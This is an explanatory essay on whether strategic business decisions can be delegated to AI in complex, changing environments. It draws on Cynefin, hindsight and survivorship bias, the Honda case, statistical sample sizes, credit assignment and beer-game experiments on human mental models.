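# Limits of Delegating Strategic Decisions to AI in Complex, Changing Environments

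## What makes a decision strategic and an environment complex

Delegating a strategic decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving an AI system the authority to make choices that bind an organisation for years, such as which market to enter or which technology to fund. Software already reorders stock and trades shares without a person approving each step. Management scholars and consultants disagree about whether it should also set an organisation's direction. Some hold that people should make such decisions because the business world is too complex and changes too fast for a system that learns from past data. Others reply that people also fail under these conditions, so the question is whether people or AI systems do less badly.

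The question became practical only recently. The AI that firms adopted over the past decade was mostly supervised learning, in which a program learns from many past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, point out that this takes structured, repeatable data, which is rarely if ever available for real strategic decisions. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and can work directly with documents such as market reports and board memos. Allen and McDonald think this makes it plausible, for the first time, that AI could carry out real strategic decisions. A language model agent is a large language model equipped with tools, such as a browser or access to a company's ordering system, that acts in many steps towards a goal.

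### Strategic decisions

Following earlier strategy research, Allen and McDonald define strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance. They list five features that make such decisions unusually hard: the parts of the decision depend on one another; the stakes are high; the commitments run over several periods, and the firm can only partly undo them; feedback is late and noisy; and decision-makers face deep uncertainty, with no clear precedent or rule to follow.

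A supermarket chain's decision to reorder shampoo meets almost none of these criteria. The chain forecasts next week's sales, places an order and finds out within days whether it ran out. An error costs a markdown or a few lost sales, and the next order can correct it. The chain has made the same choice thousands of times, so it has a long record of orders and results.

Now suppose the same chain considers opening stores abroad. Leases, warehouses and hiring commit it for years. The store format affects the choice of suppliers, which affects prices, and local rivals may cut their own prices in response. After three years of losses, the board may still not know whether entering the market was a mistake, whether only the timing was wrong, or whether the exchange rate caused most of the losses. It also cannot observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the chain not expanded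 abroad.

For AI, the lack of repetition in strategic decisions may matter more than their difficulty. AI systems have beaten human experts at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II, where an opponent reacts and the value of a move may show only much later. But those systems could learn from millions of past plays, as Allen and McDonald note, and the rules did not change. A company cannot repeat a decision such as entering the Polish grocery market anywhere near that often.

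The line between routine and strategic decisions is not sharp. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, counts even recurring choices such as price adjustments as strategic once they determine a firm's competitive posture at scale. Big decisions also have routine parts. According to *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment*, an article from the executive-education company Duke CE, AI handles the tax structures, supply-chain costs and demand modelling in a market entry better than any team. The article separates these tasks from questions such as how regulation will evolve or whether consumers will come to trust the newcomer. As a working definition, a strategic decision is a commitment of resources that shapes long-term performance, is hard to reverse and gives late, noisy feedback.

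### Complex systems and the Cynefin framework

A complex system is one whose parts react to one another and to interventions, so nobody can infer its behaviour from the parts alone. Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, contrast a Ferrari with the Brazilian rainforest. An expert mechanic can take the car apart and reassemble it without changing it. When a species dies out in the forest or a farming project reroutes a water source, everything else shifts in response. Small changes in such a system can have disproportionately large consequences. Markets are complex in the same way, since rivals react to a price cut and their reactions change how much the cut was worth.

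The contrast comes from Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in), a framework that David Snowden began developing at IBM in 1999. It sorts situations by how cause relates to effect.

In the clear domain, which Snowden and Boone still called "simple", everyone can see what causes what. In their example of loan processing, a borrower pays too little, and a clerk looks up the terms of the loan and applies them. In the complicated domain, cause and effect are also clearly related, but finding the link takes expertise, and there may be several good answers. One example is an oil company choosing where to drill.

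In the complex domain, people understand why things happened only in retrospect. Kurtz and Snowden call this retrospective coherence in *The new dynamics of strategy*, the 2003 paper that described the framework in detail. YouTube's founders could not have predicted everything people would do with streaming video, so the company watched uses emerge and then built on them. In the chaotic domain, there is no pattern to find, and a leader has to act first to restore some stability. Snowden and Boone cite the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example. A possible business example is the defective CrowdStrike software update that halted airlines, hospitals and banks in 2024, which Duke CE mentions for another purpose. For an airline's managers, the first hours probably felt chaotic in this sense, even though engineers could trace the cause.

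Snowden and Boone advise leaders in the complex domain to run experiments that are "safe to fail", watch what happens and only then respond. This advice is hard to apply to strategic decisions, which are by definition partly irreversible. A retailer can try one city before committing to a country, but it can't test the purchase of its largest rival before making it.

Cynefin is a practitioners' aid to making sense of a situation, not a tested theory. Kurtz and Snowden, its creators, write that its value lies "not so much in logical arguments or empirical verifications" as in its effect on the people who use it. French (2015), writing in *Cynefin* as a decision analyst who finds the framework useful, still describes it as "saying little that is new" and wants readers to take it with a large "pinch of salt" because its boundaries are soft. Kurtz and Snowden also warn against believing that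 everything is complex, which is in some tension with Snowden and Boone's claim, four years later, that most situations and decisions in organisations are complex.

In French's account, situations move between domains as people learn. Observers first suspect causes, then test them in controlled trials, and what was complex becomes knowable. "Complex" therefore partly describes what people have found out so far. Placing a decision in the complex domain does not prove that no person or machine could learn to make it better.

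### Change and uncertainty

An environment is non-stationary when the relation between actions and results changes over time. Results can fluctuate while that relation stays the same. Ice-cream sales vary with the weather, but old sales data remain a good guide as long as a shop sells about as many cones on a hot day as it did last year. If a rival then starts a delivery service, a price cut that used to bring in a thousand customers may bring in two hundred, which makes the old data less reliable. Non-stationarity is distinct from complexity, since a change in the tax code can disrupt even a very simple business.

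Strategic environments tend to have both properties. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes them as non-stationary, with competitors who react, people who game the metrics and little feedback from big moves. Duke CE points to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz after US and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February 2026, which caused a crisis in energy markets and worsened the outlook for world trade.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a separate distinction, between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, as French summarises it, the decision-maker knows the probabilities. Under what is now called Knightian uncertainty, some probabilities are effectively unknown, and sometimes the list of possible outcomes is too.

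Suppose entering a market costs 50 million and brings in 200 million if the government opens it to foreign firms, but nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of opening, the expected gain in millions is 200*p* − 50, so entry pays on average when *p* is above one quarter. With good evidence that *p* is 0.4, the expected gain is 30 million, and a firm that could survive the loss has reason to enter. But if reasonable people could defend any value of *p* between 0 and 1, the expected result could be anywhere from a loss of 50 million to a gain of 150 million, and the firm can't use the formula to decide whether to enter, even though it is still correct.

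Roger Spitz, a former investment banker who runs the foresight consultancy Techistential, distinguishes two situations that both count as Knightian uncertainty. In the Pondering AI interview *The Future of Human Decision Making with Roger Spitz*, he uses "uncertainty" when people know the possible outcomes but not their odds, and "deep uncertainty" when they can't even agree on the outcomes.

Not everyone accepts the distinction. French reports that followers of the Bayesian school, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, have usually argued that one should either put a probability on an uncertainty or resolve it by clarifying what people mean. On that view, a board that enters the market to make money has in effect bet that *p* exceeds one quarter, whether or not anybody wrote the number down. (French works in this tradition himself but has softened his position.)

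People cope with such situations by using mental models, which are simplified pictures of how a system works, to predict the effects of actions. For example, a manager who believes that shoppers go wherever prices are lowest will expect a price cut to work abroad as it did at home.

### Advising, executing and deciding

Delegating a decision, strictly speaking, means handing over the right to make it. When a company enters a new market, an AI system advises if it gathers figures, drafts scenarios and recommends a country. It executes if it runs the new stores' daily pricing within limits that managers have set. It decides if it picks the country and commits the money without a person having the final say.

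*Can AI Do Strategy?* describes four levels of AI involvement in strategy, modelled on a strategist's career. As an analyst, the AI summarises information, and as an associate it proposes options within a frame that people have set. As a unit manager, it makes recurring decisions under budgets and rules, and as a chief executive it shapes the firm's direction through acquisitions or market entry. The top level includes both AI that proposes major moves and AI that enacts them, but these are worth separating because a system that proposes a merger to a board that can refuse is still an adviser.

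Spitz distinguishes prediction from prescription. In the Pondering AI interview, he welcomes algorithms that support human decisions but objects when they make decisions autonomously in a complex world.

In practice, an adviser can have much of the power to decide. Duke CE cites a 2026 study by the research organisation RAND that splits every decision into structuring it (defining the problem and the options) and choosing among the options. An AI system that cuts forty countries to a shortlist of three has made most of the choice before the board votes.

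### The case for keeping strategic decisions with people

Spitz argues that such decisions should stay with people, and the Duke CE article, which presents his firm's view, makes the case at greater length. Some academics agree. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the strategy scholar Teppo Felin thinks AI cannot do strategy because it is inherently backward-looking. Mari Sako, another contributor to the special issue, compares strategy to professional work that moves from diagnosis through inference to treatment. She expects the last stage, choosing a course of action for a particular case, to be the hardest to automate.

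Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. In a complex system, people can tell the effects of a choice only afterwards, if at all.
2. AI systems learn from recorded outcomes.
3. The environment changes, so the record misleads.
4. People can do something that does not depend on that record, or, failing that, people must answer for the choice.

Strategic decisions should therefore stay with people.

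Duke CE sums up the second and third premises in the remark that "there is no data on the future". It gives the example of a model that recommends doubling down on a market which an experienced team already senses is turning. The model's data include no regime shift (a lasting change in how the market works), and they support doubling down until one arrives. The example assumes that the team is right, but teams also sense turns that never come.

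The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which makes two different claims. The first is that people are able to redefine a problem or invent an option with no precedent. Duke CE's example is Muhammad Ali, who beat George Foreman in 1974 with the unprecedented "rope-a-dope". This is weak evidence, because Ali's strategy is famous for having worked, and a fair test would also count the unprecedented strategies that failed. The second claim is about responsibility. Handing a major decision to an algorithm can let a leader escape blame, because an error that would have hurt the leader's career becomes "a vendor problem".

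The counter-argument is that people face the same obstacles. Managers also learn from outcomes that arrive late and from conditions that have since changed. Snowden and Boone observe that people decide from past patterns of success and failure rather than logical rules, and they warn of "entrained thinking", in which experience and success blind people to new approaches. Duke CE describes how economists and policymakers failed to foresee the American inflation that followed the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, and how Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen later admitted she had been wrong. The article uses this example to show the limits of data, but it illustrates the limits of expert judgement at least as well.

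Defenders of human decision-making concede much of this. Spitz told Pondering AI that neither AI nor humans are very good at complex decisions. He thinks people *should* be good at them, given their intuition and creativity, but that education hasn't prepared them. Duke CE grants that people do not predict better than machines. With that conceded, the first three premises no longer favour either side, and the claim about ability needs evidence that people choose better when past data offer no guide.

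The remaining question is who decides better, and at what risk. *Can AI Do Strategy?* takes a similar view, treating demonstrated performance as the ground for delegation, whether or not the system reasons as a person would. Its precedent is algorithmic trading, where decision rights moved to machines quickly once an accepted measure showed that they did better. Risk needs separate attention because two decision-makers can do equally well on average while one of them occasionally ruins the firm. Spitz makes the related point that an estimated probability of 0.5 per cent may be wrong, and is little comfort if the event would wipe out the company.

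The counter-argument does not refute the claim about responsibility, because that claim does not depend on who predicts better. But the claim may prove less than its defenders want, since shareholders can hold directors to account for handing a decision to a machine, much as they do for appointing a bad chief executive.

The first premise also makes the comparison difficult. If a firm can't tell, even years later, whether entering a market was the right choice, it will struggle to tell whether the manager or the AI would have chosen better.

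## When cause and effect can be told only afterwards

The first premise of the case against delegation rests on retrospective coherence, Kurtz and Snowden's term for events making causal sense only afterwards. Snowden and Boone add that hindsight does not lead to foresight in such cases, because outside conditions and the system itself keep changing.

The two papers differ on how much people can learn from hindsight. Snowden and Boone write that people do come to understand why things happened, but only afterwards. Kurtz and Snowden make the weaker claim that once a pattern has settled, the path to it looks logical, but it was one of many possible paths, and any of the others would have looked logical too. If they are right, a convincing explanation is poor evidence that anyone has found the cause, because a different result would have had an equally convincing explanation.

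The term "retrospective coherence" combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that nobody can predict how the system will behave. The second is that nobody can identify what caused a result, even years later, because history happens only once and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The third is that people looking back see a pattern that was not there.

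A company can't predict which of its thousand servers will fail next month, but once one has failed, an engineer can open it and find the burnt-out part. Conversely, a toy shop that advertises every December can predict its December sales quite well but not know what the advertising contributes, because it has never gone through a December without it. People can also see patterns that aren't there. A written record of what they expected can guard against this, though it doesn't make the system any more predictable.

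### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 psychology paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* is the classic evidence for false patterns. In his first experiment, Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. The others also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, but different groups were given different endings, so most of these students read a false one. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes, based on the passage.

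The table shows the average estimates for the Gurkha war among English-speaking students, in groups of 20.

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated a Gurkha victory as much more likely, on the same evidence, than students who had read no ending. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across four events, people rated an outcome as more likely when it had been reported to them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale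 of relevance, students who believed the British had won gave this fact 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

Raising the probability is not necessarily a mistake. As Fischhoff acknowledges, someone who had already seen several such wars could reasonably learn from one more. But people also failed to notice that their estimates had changed. In his second experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have without it, yet they rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had not known the ending. In the third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and their guesses for an outcome were 8.7 points higher if they had read that it happened.

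People misremember their own predictions in a similar way. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked again two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred. Managers who remember their own forecasts this way will find few surprises in the past and little reason to revise their beliefs. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at Fischhoff's work, describes the extreme case, in which the past seems to contain no surprises and the future is likely to bring many.

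Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, finding a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Attempts from 2024 and 2025 failed, but both also studied depressive symptoms and may belong to the same project, so they may not be independent.

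Psychologists also disagree about whether the bias is an error. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which Groß and colleagues asked people to estimate the populations of countries. Participants showed hindsight bias even when they learned the figures for other countries, and their estimates for new countries also improved. On this reading, people misremember their old estimates because they have learned something. That learning would help a manager with later decisions, but it would not help anyone judge a decision already made.

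Kurtz and Snowden use a workshop exercise that may weaken the sense that past events were inevitable. Participants reconstruct an organisation's history backwards from the present and mark its turning points. They then choose an outcome that seems inconceivable and work backwards from it, inventing events until the invented history joins the real one. The exercise can remind a board that events might have gone differently, but it can't show how likely the alternatives were.

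Software can store its forecasts and retrieve them unchanged, which protects against misremembering them. A board can get the same protection by recording its estimates in the minutes. Language models, however, learn mostly from text written after the events it describes. Oeberst and colleagues documented hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles in 2018, and a model trained on such articles may also present events as more inevitable than they were.

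### Superstitious learning and missing failures

People with perfect memories can still draw the wrong lesson from experience. In a 1988 review of research on how organisations learn, Barbara Levitt and James March used the term superstitious learning for cases in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions affected the results. This happens easily when results hardly depend on what the firm does. A firm grows attached to whatever it happened to try in very good times, when almost any policy succeeds, and keeps changing its policies in very bad times, when almost everything fails.

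Suppose that during a housing boom 90 per cent of new furniture shops make money, wherever they open. If a chain opens ten shops on high streets, about nine will succeed, and its managers will probably conclude that high streets are good locations. They have no shops in retail parks for comparison, and an algorithm that learned from the chain's own records would lack that comparison too.

Studying other firms introduces a different error. In a 2003 paper, the management scholar Jerker Denrell pointed out that people mostly observe firms that have survived. He called this the undersampling of failure and showed that it makes risky practices look better than they are.

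Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn a 10 per cent return, while another 100 firms bet everything on one product. Half of the bold firms earn 50 per cent, and the other half lose 30 per cent and close. Both policies return 10 per cent on average. But a researcher who visits only the surviving firms will find the bold ones earning 50 per cent and the cautious ones 10, and may well conclude that boldness produces higher returns.

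Researchers can correct survivorship bias by including failed firms where bankruptcy records or company registers exist. More data on surviving firms doesn't correct it. A language model trained on a million success stories would have the same bias as a manager who had read ten, though its output might sound more confident.

### Honda's entry into the United States

Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market shows that people can misidentify the causes of a success even when it is famous and the witnesses cooperate. Honda founded its American subsidiary in 1959, and by the mid-1960s it was selling nearly half of all motorcycles in the country.

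The first influential explanation of Honda's success came from Boston Consulting Group, which the British government had asked what to do about Britain's failing motorcycle industry. Its report, *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (1975), attributed the success to scale. High sales volumes lowered production costs, which let Honda sell small motorcycles cheaply and then enter the market for larger ones. Many readers took this as a description of deliberate long-term strategy.

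Richard Pascale, a management scholar, interviewed the Honda executives who had run the entry and published a very different account in 1984. They said their only strategy had been to see whether they could sell something in the United States. *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success* (Kay, 2004) retells the story. Dealers treated the visitors rudely, and the few motorcycles they sold leaked oil because Americans rode them harder than was possible in Japan. The executives imported some Super Cubs, Honda's small 50cc model, for their own trips around Los Angeles. Passers-by showed interest, and eventually a buyer from the retailer Sears approached them. Even the advertising slogan about meeting "the nicest people" on a Honda came from a student on a summer assignment.

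Kay concludes that "only the naive will believe either account". He thinks successful strategy mixes luck with judgement and that nobody can tell how much each contributed, even with hindsight.

Both sources have weaknesses. The consultants worked backwards from Honda's market position, which tends to make its path there look planned. Pascale's witnesses were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. Hindsight bias alone would have made them remember more foresight than they had, so it does not explain their account of improvising. But executives may have other reasons to tell a modest and entertaining story.

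Strategy scholars argued about the case for decades. *The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (Mintzberg, 1996) brought together old and new contributions, and Mair's *Learning from Japan?* examined how strategy theorists had interpreted the company. In *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (2016), Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron accept the consultants' economics but dispute their account of how Honda made decisions, and propose another explanation. Their evidence includes recorded interviews with Kihachiro Kawashima, who ran the subsidiary until 1965, and a new interview with the last surviving member of the original team.

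Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron argue that Kawashima followed precedents set by his mentor in Japan, Honda's chief strategist Takeo Fujisawa. Fujisawa didn't know about some of the choices that came up in America, so he could not have planned them. But Kawashima was not simply improvising, because he was in effect asking what Fujisawa would have wanted. They see the advance into larger motorcycles as a response to changing tastes, which Fujisawa noticed while dealing with a sales crisis in 1966. The record does suggest deliberate choice on one point. According to Honda's own history, Fujisawa was wary of relying on an outside distributor because its interests might take priority over Honda's.

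These accounts mainly concern how Honda's managers made their decisions. It is even harder to tell whether those decisions caused Honda's success. Yamaha and Suzuki also later sold large numbers of motorcycles in America, which suggests that low costs and rising demand mattered more than the Sears buyer. But they may have benefited from a market that Honda had opened. There is also no equally famous case study of a company that took a similar approach and failed, which could be compared with Honda's.

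The practical lessons conflict too. A board following the consultants' version would build volume at home before going abroad, while one following Pascale's would send a small team and let it adapt. A language model has probably been trained on both, and more retellings of the same success won't show which advice is better.

### How many decisions a firm would need

Many cases might separate skill from luck where one case can't, because luck averages out, but it takes a large number of them. Suppose half of a firm's big decisions succeed, and the firm wants to know whether a new policy works, such as always getting an outside review first. Suppose also that the policy does in fact raise the chance of success to 60 per cent.

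By a common statistical standard, a test should give a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time if the policy does nothing, and should detect the improvement 80 per cent of the time if it is real. The number of decisions the firm needs is then

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance, and the denominator is the improvement the firm hopes to detect.

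At two strategic decisions a year, 194 decisions take 97 years. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the decisions are independent, that the odds stay constant for a century, and that the firm knows its old success rate exactly. If the firm must also measure the old rate, it needs about 388 decisions with the policy and another 388 without it.

After ten years the firm has made 20 decisions. The good policy produces 12 successes on average, but a useless policy has about a one in four chance of producing at least that many. The good policy also has about a one in four chance of producing 10 or fewer. So a firm that judges by its own record can easily keep a useless policy or drop a good one.

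Large effects are much easier to detect. About 20 decisions are enough to detect a rise from 50 to 80 per cent, so a decade of experience can be enough to identify an extremely good or bad policy. A board also has to choose before it reaches statistical certainty, so it is better off with weak evidence than with none.

The same calculation applies to comparing a manager with an AI system. If the manager's decisions succeed 50 per cent of the time and the system's 60 per cent, a reliable comparison needs about 388 decisions from each. No firm will make that many acquisitions or market entries, so a few good years under either one are weak evidence of which decides better.

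### Credit assignment

The calculation above also made the problem look easier by assuming that each decision has its own result. In practice, a firm changes its prices, replaces a supplier, opens a warehouse and hires a new sales director, and then sees one profit figure. Working out which of many earlier actions produced a later result is called credit assignment. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961, asking which moves deserve the credit when a program wins a long game.

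The question is central to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards. If the reward comes only at the end of a game, a simple method is to make every action the program took more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This also makes a blunder more likely if the program won anyway. But over many games the blunder turns up more often in losses, so the program gradually learns to avoid it.

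The number of games needed depends on how many actions affect the result. Suppose a learner makes 20 decisions, each between an option that adds a point to the final score and one that takes a point away. It chooses at random and sees only the total. The first decision makes a difference of 2 points, but the other 19 cause the total to vary with a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4. A learner that compares average totals needs roughly 150 complete runs to detect the effect of the first decision by the standard used above. With 80 decisions, it needs about 620.

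A learner that knew the points add up could do far better by solving for all 20 effects from about 20 suitable runs. In a complex system, the effects depend on one another. A new warehouse may pay off only if the firm also changes its store format, and 20 choices between two options have more than a million combinations.

Reinforcement learning programs can reduce the delay by learning to estimate how promising each intermediate position is. They then credit a move with the change in that estimate instead of waiting for the end of the game. Managers do something similar when they judge a new shop by its repeat customers before it makes a profit. But the estimate has to be based on finished cases or a theory of the business. A chess program can play millions of games to the end, while a retailer may have completed only two foreign expansions. The repeat customers in its third may be bargain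 hunters who leave when the opening discounts stop.

### Recovering some of the causes

Still, one case can be enough to establish a cause in business when people understand the mechanism and the effect is large and quick. If a warehouse burns down and deliveries stop the next morning, people can identify the cause without studying other fires.

Experiments can supply a substitute for the missing counterfactual. Nobody can observe what one customer would have done under a different policy, but if a firm chooses at random which customers or regions get the policy, the rest show what would have happened on average. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis reported such tests at eBay in 2015. Ordinary sales data made the company's search advertising look very profitable, because people who clicked on the advertisements often went on to buy. When eBay switched the advertising off in some regions, sales hardly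 fell. Most of those customers would have come anyway. (Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" puts predicting what people will do and predicting the effect of an intervention on separate rungs for this kind of reason.)

Researchers can sometimes run randomised experiments on whole businesses. In 2013 Bloom and colleagues reported one in which randomly chosen Indian textile plants received free consulting on management practices. Productivity in those plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The experiment produced causal knowledge about how to run a company, but it concerns practices such as quality control and stock-keeping, which a plant can adopt piece by piece.

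Pooling data across firms eases the shortage of cases. If 97 firms follow the same policy and each makes two big decisions a year, together they make 194 decisions in one year, which would take a single firm 97 years. Their results won't be independent, however, because a recession affects all of them at once. If any two results have a correlation of just 0.05, the 194 decisions carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Comparing these firms with others that didn't follow the policy that year removes much of the problem, provided the two groups are otherwise alike. They often aren't, since well-run firms may be quicker to adopt a good policy.

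Natural experiments, in which a law or an accident of timing affects some firms but not similar ones, can help with that objection. If one state allows supermarkets to sell wine and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can reasonably compare shops on either side of the border. But they can answer only the questions that such events make it possible to study, which may not include the one the board is considering.

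A simulation lets a firm rerun history from the same starting point and change a single decision. The firm can then see exactly what the other decision would have led to, but only in the simulated market. Kurtz and Snowden doubt that simulations can predict what people will do. In their view, people switch between identities, change the rules they live by and respond to distant events, while simulated agents typically follow fixed rules. They use simulation to explore possibilities but not to recommend a course of action. They wrote this in 2003, long before language models could simulate customers or rivals. Such models may overcome the reliance on fixed rules, but simulated customers that are more articulate don't necessarily match real customers' behavior more accurately.

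People and AI systems can both use all these methods. Software can more easily combine records from thousands of firms or rerun a simulation a million times. Managers may know things that were never recorded, such as the private quarrel that made a supplier pull out. Neither managers nor software can observe what would have happened if the firm had chosen otherwise, so this limit is not in itself a reason to prefer the manager.

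When cause and effect can be told only afterwards, the usual argument from experience is, if anything, weaker. A director who has spent thirty years in the trade, at two major decisions a year, has seen the results of about 60, with no comparison group.

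## The limits of human mental models

With so few past decisions to learn from, a director has to rely on a mental model of the business. Such a model can make up for missing experience. For example, a shopkeeper who understands that the shop across the road will match a price cut doesn't need to go through repeated price wars to learn it. The case for human judgement therefore depends partly on how good people's mental models are. Researchers can test this in simulations, where they know what causes what.

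### Bounded rationality

In the 1950s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that people can't choose the way economic theory assumed, by comparing every option and all its consequences. They lack the information, the time and the ability to calculate. Simon called this bounded rationality. In his account, people search until they find an option that is good enough. For example, a board choosing among forty countries looks at a few that somebody has suggested and picks one that meets its requirements.

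Relying on a simplified mental model can be sensible, since further searching takes time and money. It causes problems when the model leaves out something that matters, and people tend to leave out the same few things.

People often overlook delays, feedback and side effects when they reason about complex systems. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) gives the example of an electric cooker that stays hot after the cook turns it off, so people who forget the delay overcook their food. Feedback occurs when a firm that produces more pushes down the market price, which may change how much it should have produced. A side effect occurs when a shop dismisses staff to save money and loses the customers who came for the staff's advice.

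People have trouble with accumulation even in very simple cases. In 2009 Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Fewer than half could tell when the store was fullest. Many picked the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, but a store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave.

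### The beer game

The beer game, a board game MIT developed to teach management, combines several of these difficulties. Four players each run one stage of a supply chain: the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory. Every week they fill incoming orders and decide how much beer to order from the next stage up or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed but not delivered costs a dollar. The players all try to keep the team's total cost low, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

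Customers buy four cases a week at first. In week 5 they switch to eight, and they buy eight every week from then on.

Sterman collected 48 games, discarded those with bookkeeping errors and analysed the remaining 11. The 44 players included students and senior executives. The average team ran up costs of $2,028, against a benchmark of $204. To set the benchmark, Sterman took a rule much like the one the players seemed to follow, gave it only the information they had, and searched for its best settings, since a perfect policy would be too hard to compute.

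The games all went wrong in a similar way. Stocks ran down, players ordered more and more, and then far too much beer arrived. Factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, though customers never bought more than eight. Orders swung more widely at each stage further from the customer, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

### Why players order too much

The rule that Sterman fitted to the players' decisions is

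order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × beer on order),

or zero if the result is negative. Beer that the player owes counts as negative stock. The number *α* is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and *β* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. On average, the rule explained 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders.

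The best setting for both *α* and *β* was 1. The players' average *α* was 0.26. Their average *β* was 0.34, which means they acted as if two-thirds of the beer on its way to them did not exist. Sterman compares this to a hungry restaurant guest who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet.

A simplified example shows how this turns a single rise in demand into swings in orders. In week 1, a retailer's customers go from buying four cases of beer a week to eight. Beer arrives three weeks after the retailer orders it, and the supplier never runs out. If the retailer ignores beer on order, it orders what customers bought that week plus whatever is missing from a target stock of 12 cases. If it counts beer on order, it orders enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders to 36 cases, which covers the 12 in target stock and three weeks of sales.

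| Week | Stock, ignoring beer on order | Order | Stock, counting beer on order | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
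| 13 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

In week 1 the careless retailer is four cases short and orders four extra. The extra cases take three weeks to arrive, so in week 2 it orders them again, along with four more. By week 4 it has ordered 32 extra cases to fill a gap that was never larger than 12. When the beer arrives, the retailer orders nothing for four weeks, which causes the next shortage. The careful retailer places one large order and is back to normal in week 4.

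The retailer's supplier, a wholesaler, would fare worse. If it started from the same position and also ignored beer on order, it would owe the retailer 24 cases by week 3 and would order 56. This example is more severe than the typical game because most players corrected shortfalls more slowly.

The players wrote down their orders every week, so they didn't have to guess how much they had ordered. Sterman suggests that players give beer on order less attention because it is less visible than stock and costs nothing until it arrives.

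Players also misread what had happened. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw customer demand, most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases. Many blamed the customers and said they needed better forecasts. But Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the bullwhip effect persisted even when all the players knew the distribution of demand. A manager who blames a shortage on fickle customers will learn little from the next one, even without hindsight bias.

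Sterman thinks the problem in the economy is that firms can't see what their competitors have started, not that real managers forget their own orders. If ten developers each put up a building to fill the same office shortage, all ten may be acting sensibly on what they know, but the city will still end up with far too many offices. A better memory would not help them, and their decision is closer to a strategic one than ordering beer is.

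### Dörner's towns and regions

From the 1970s on, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people much broader tasks. In one, they had almost unlimited power to develop Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa. Many participants improved medical care and the food supply, and for a while things went well. Then the population outgrew the harvests and famine followed. In a similar simulation about cattle herders in the Sahel, participants drilled wells so that the herds could grow, and the larger herds used up the pasture and the groundwater.

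In another study, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. Some left the town prosperous, while others ruined it. Intelligence test scores barely predicted who did well, though later researchers partly attributed this to unreliable measures of success.

*How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* (Grisogono, 2020) summarises this line of research. About 90 per cent of participants failed. They often had early successes, then had to deal with the side effects, and their remedies caused further problems. They settled on an explanation too soon and defended it despite contrary evidence. The other 10 per cent were, above all, better at tolerating ambiguity. They also built a picture of the causes, treated surprises as information and kept questioning their own views.

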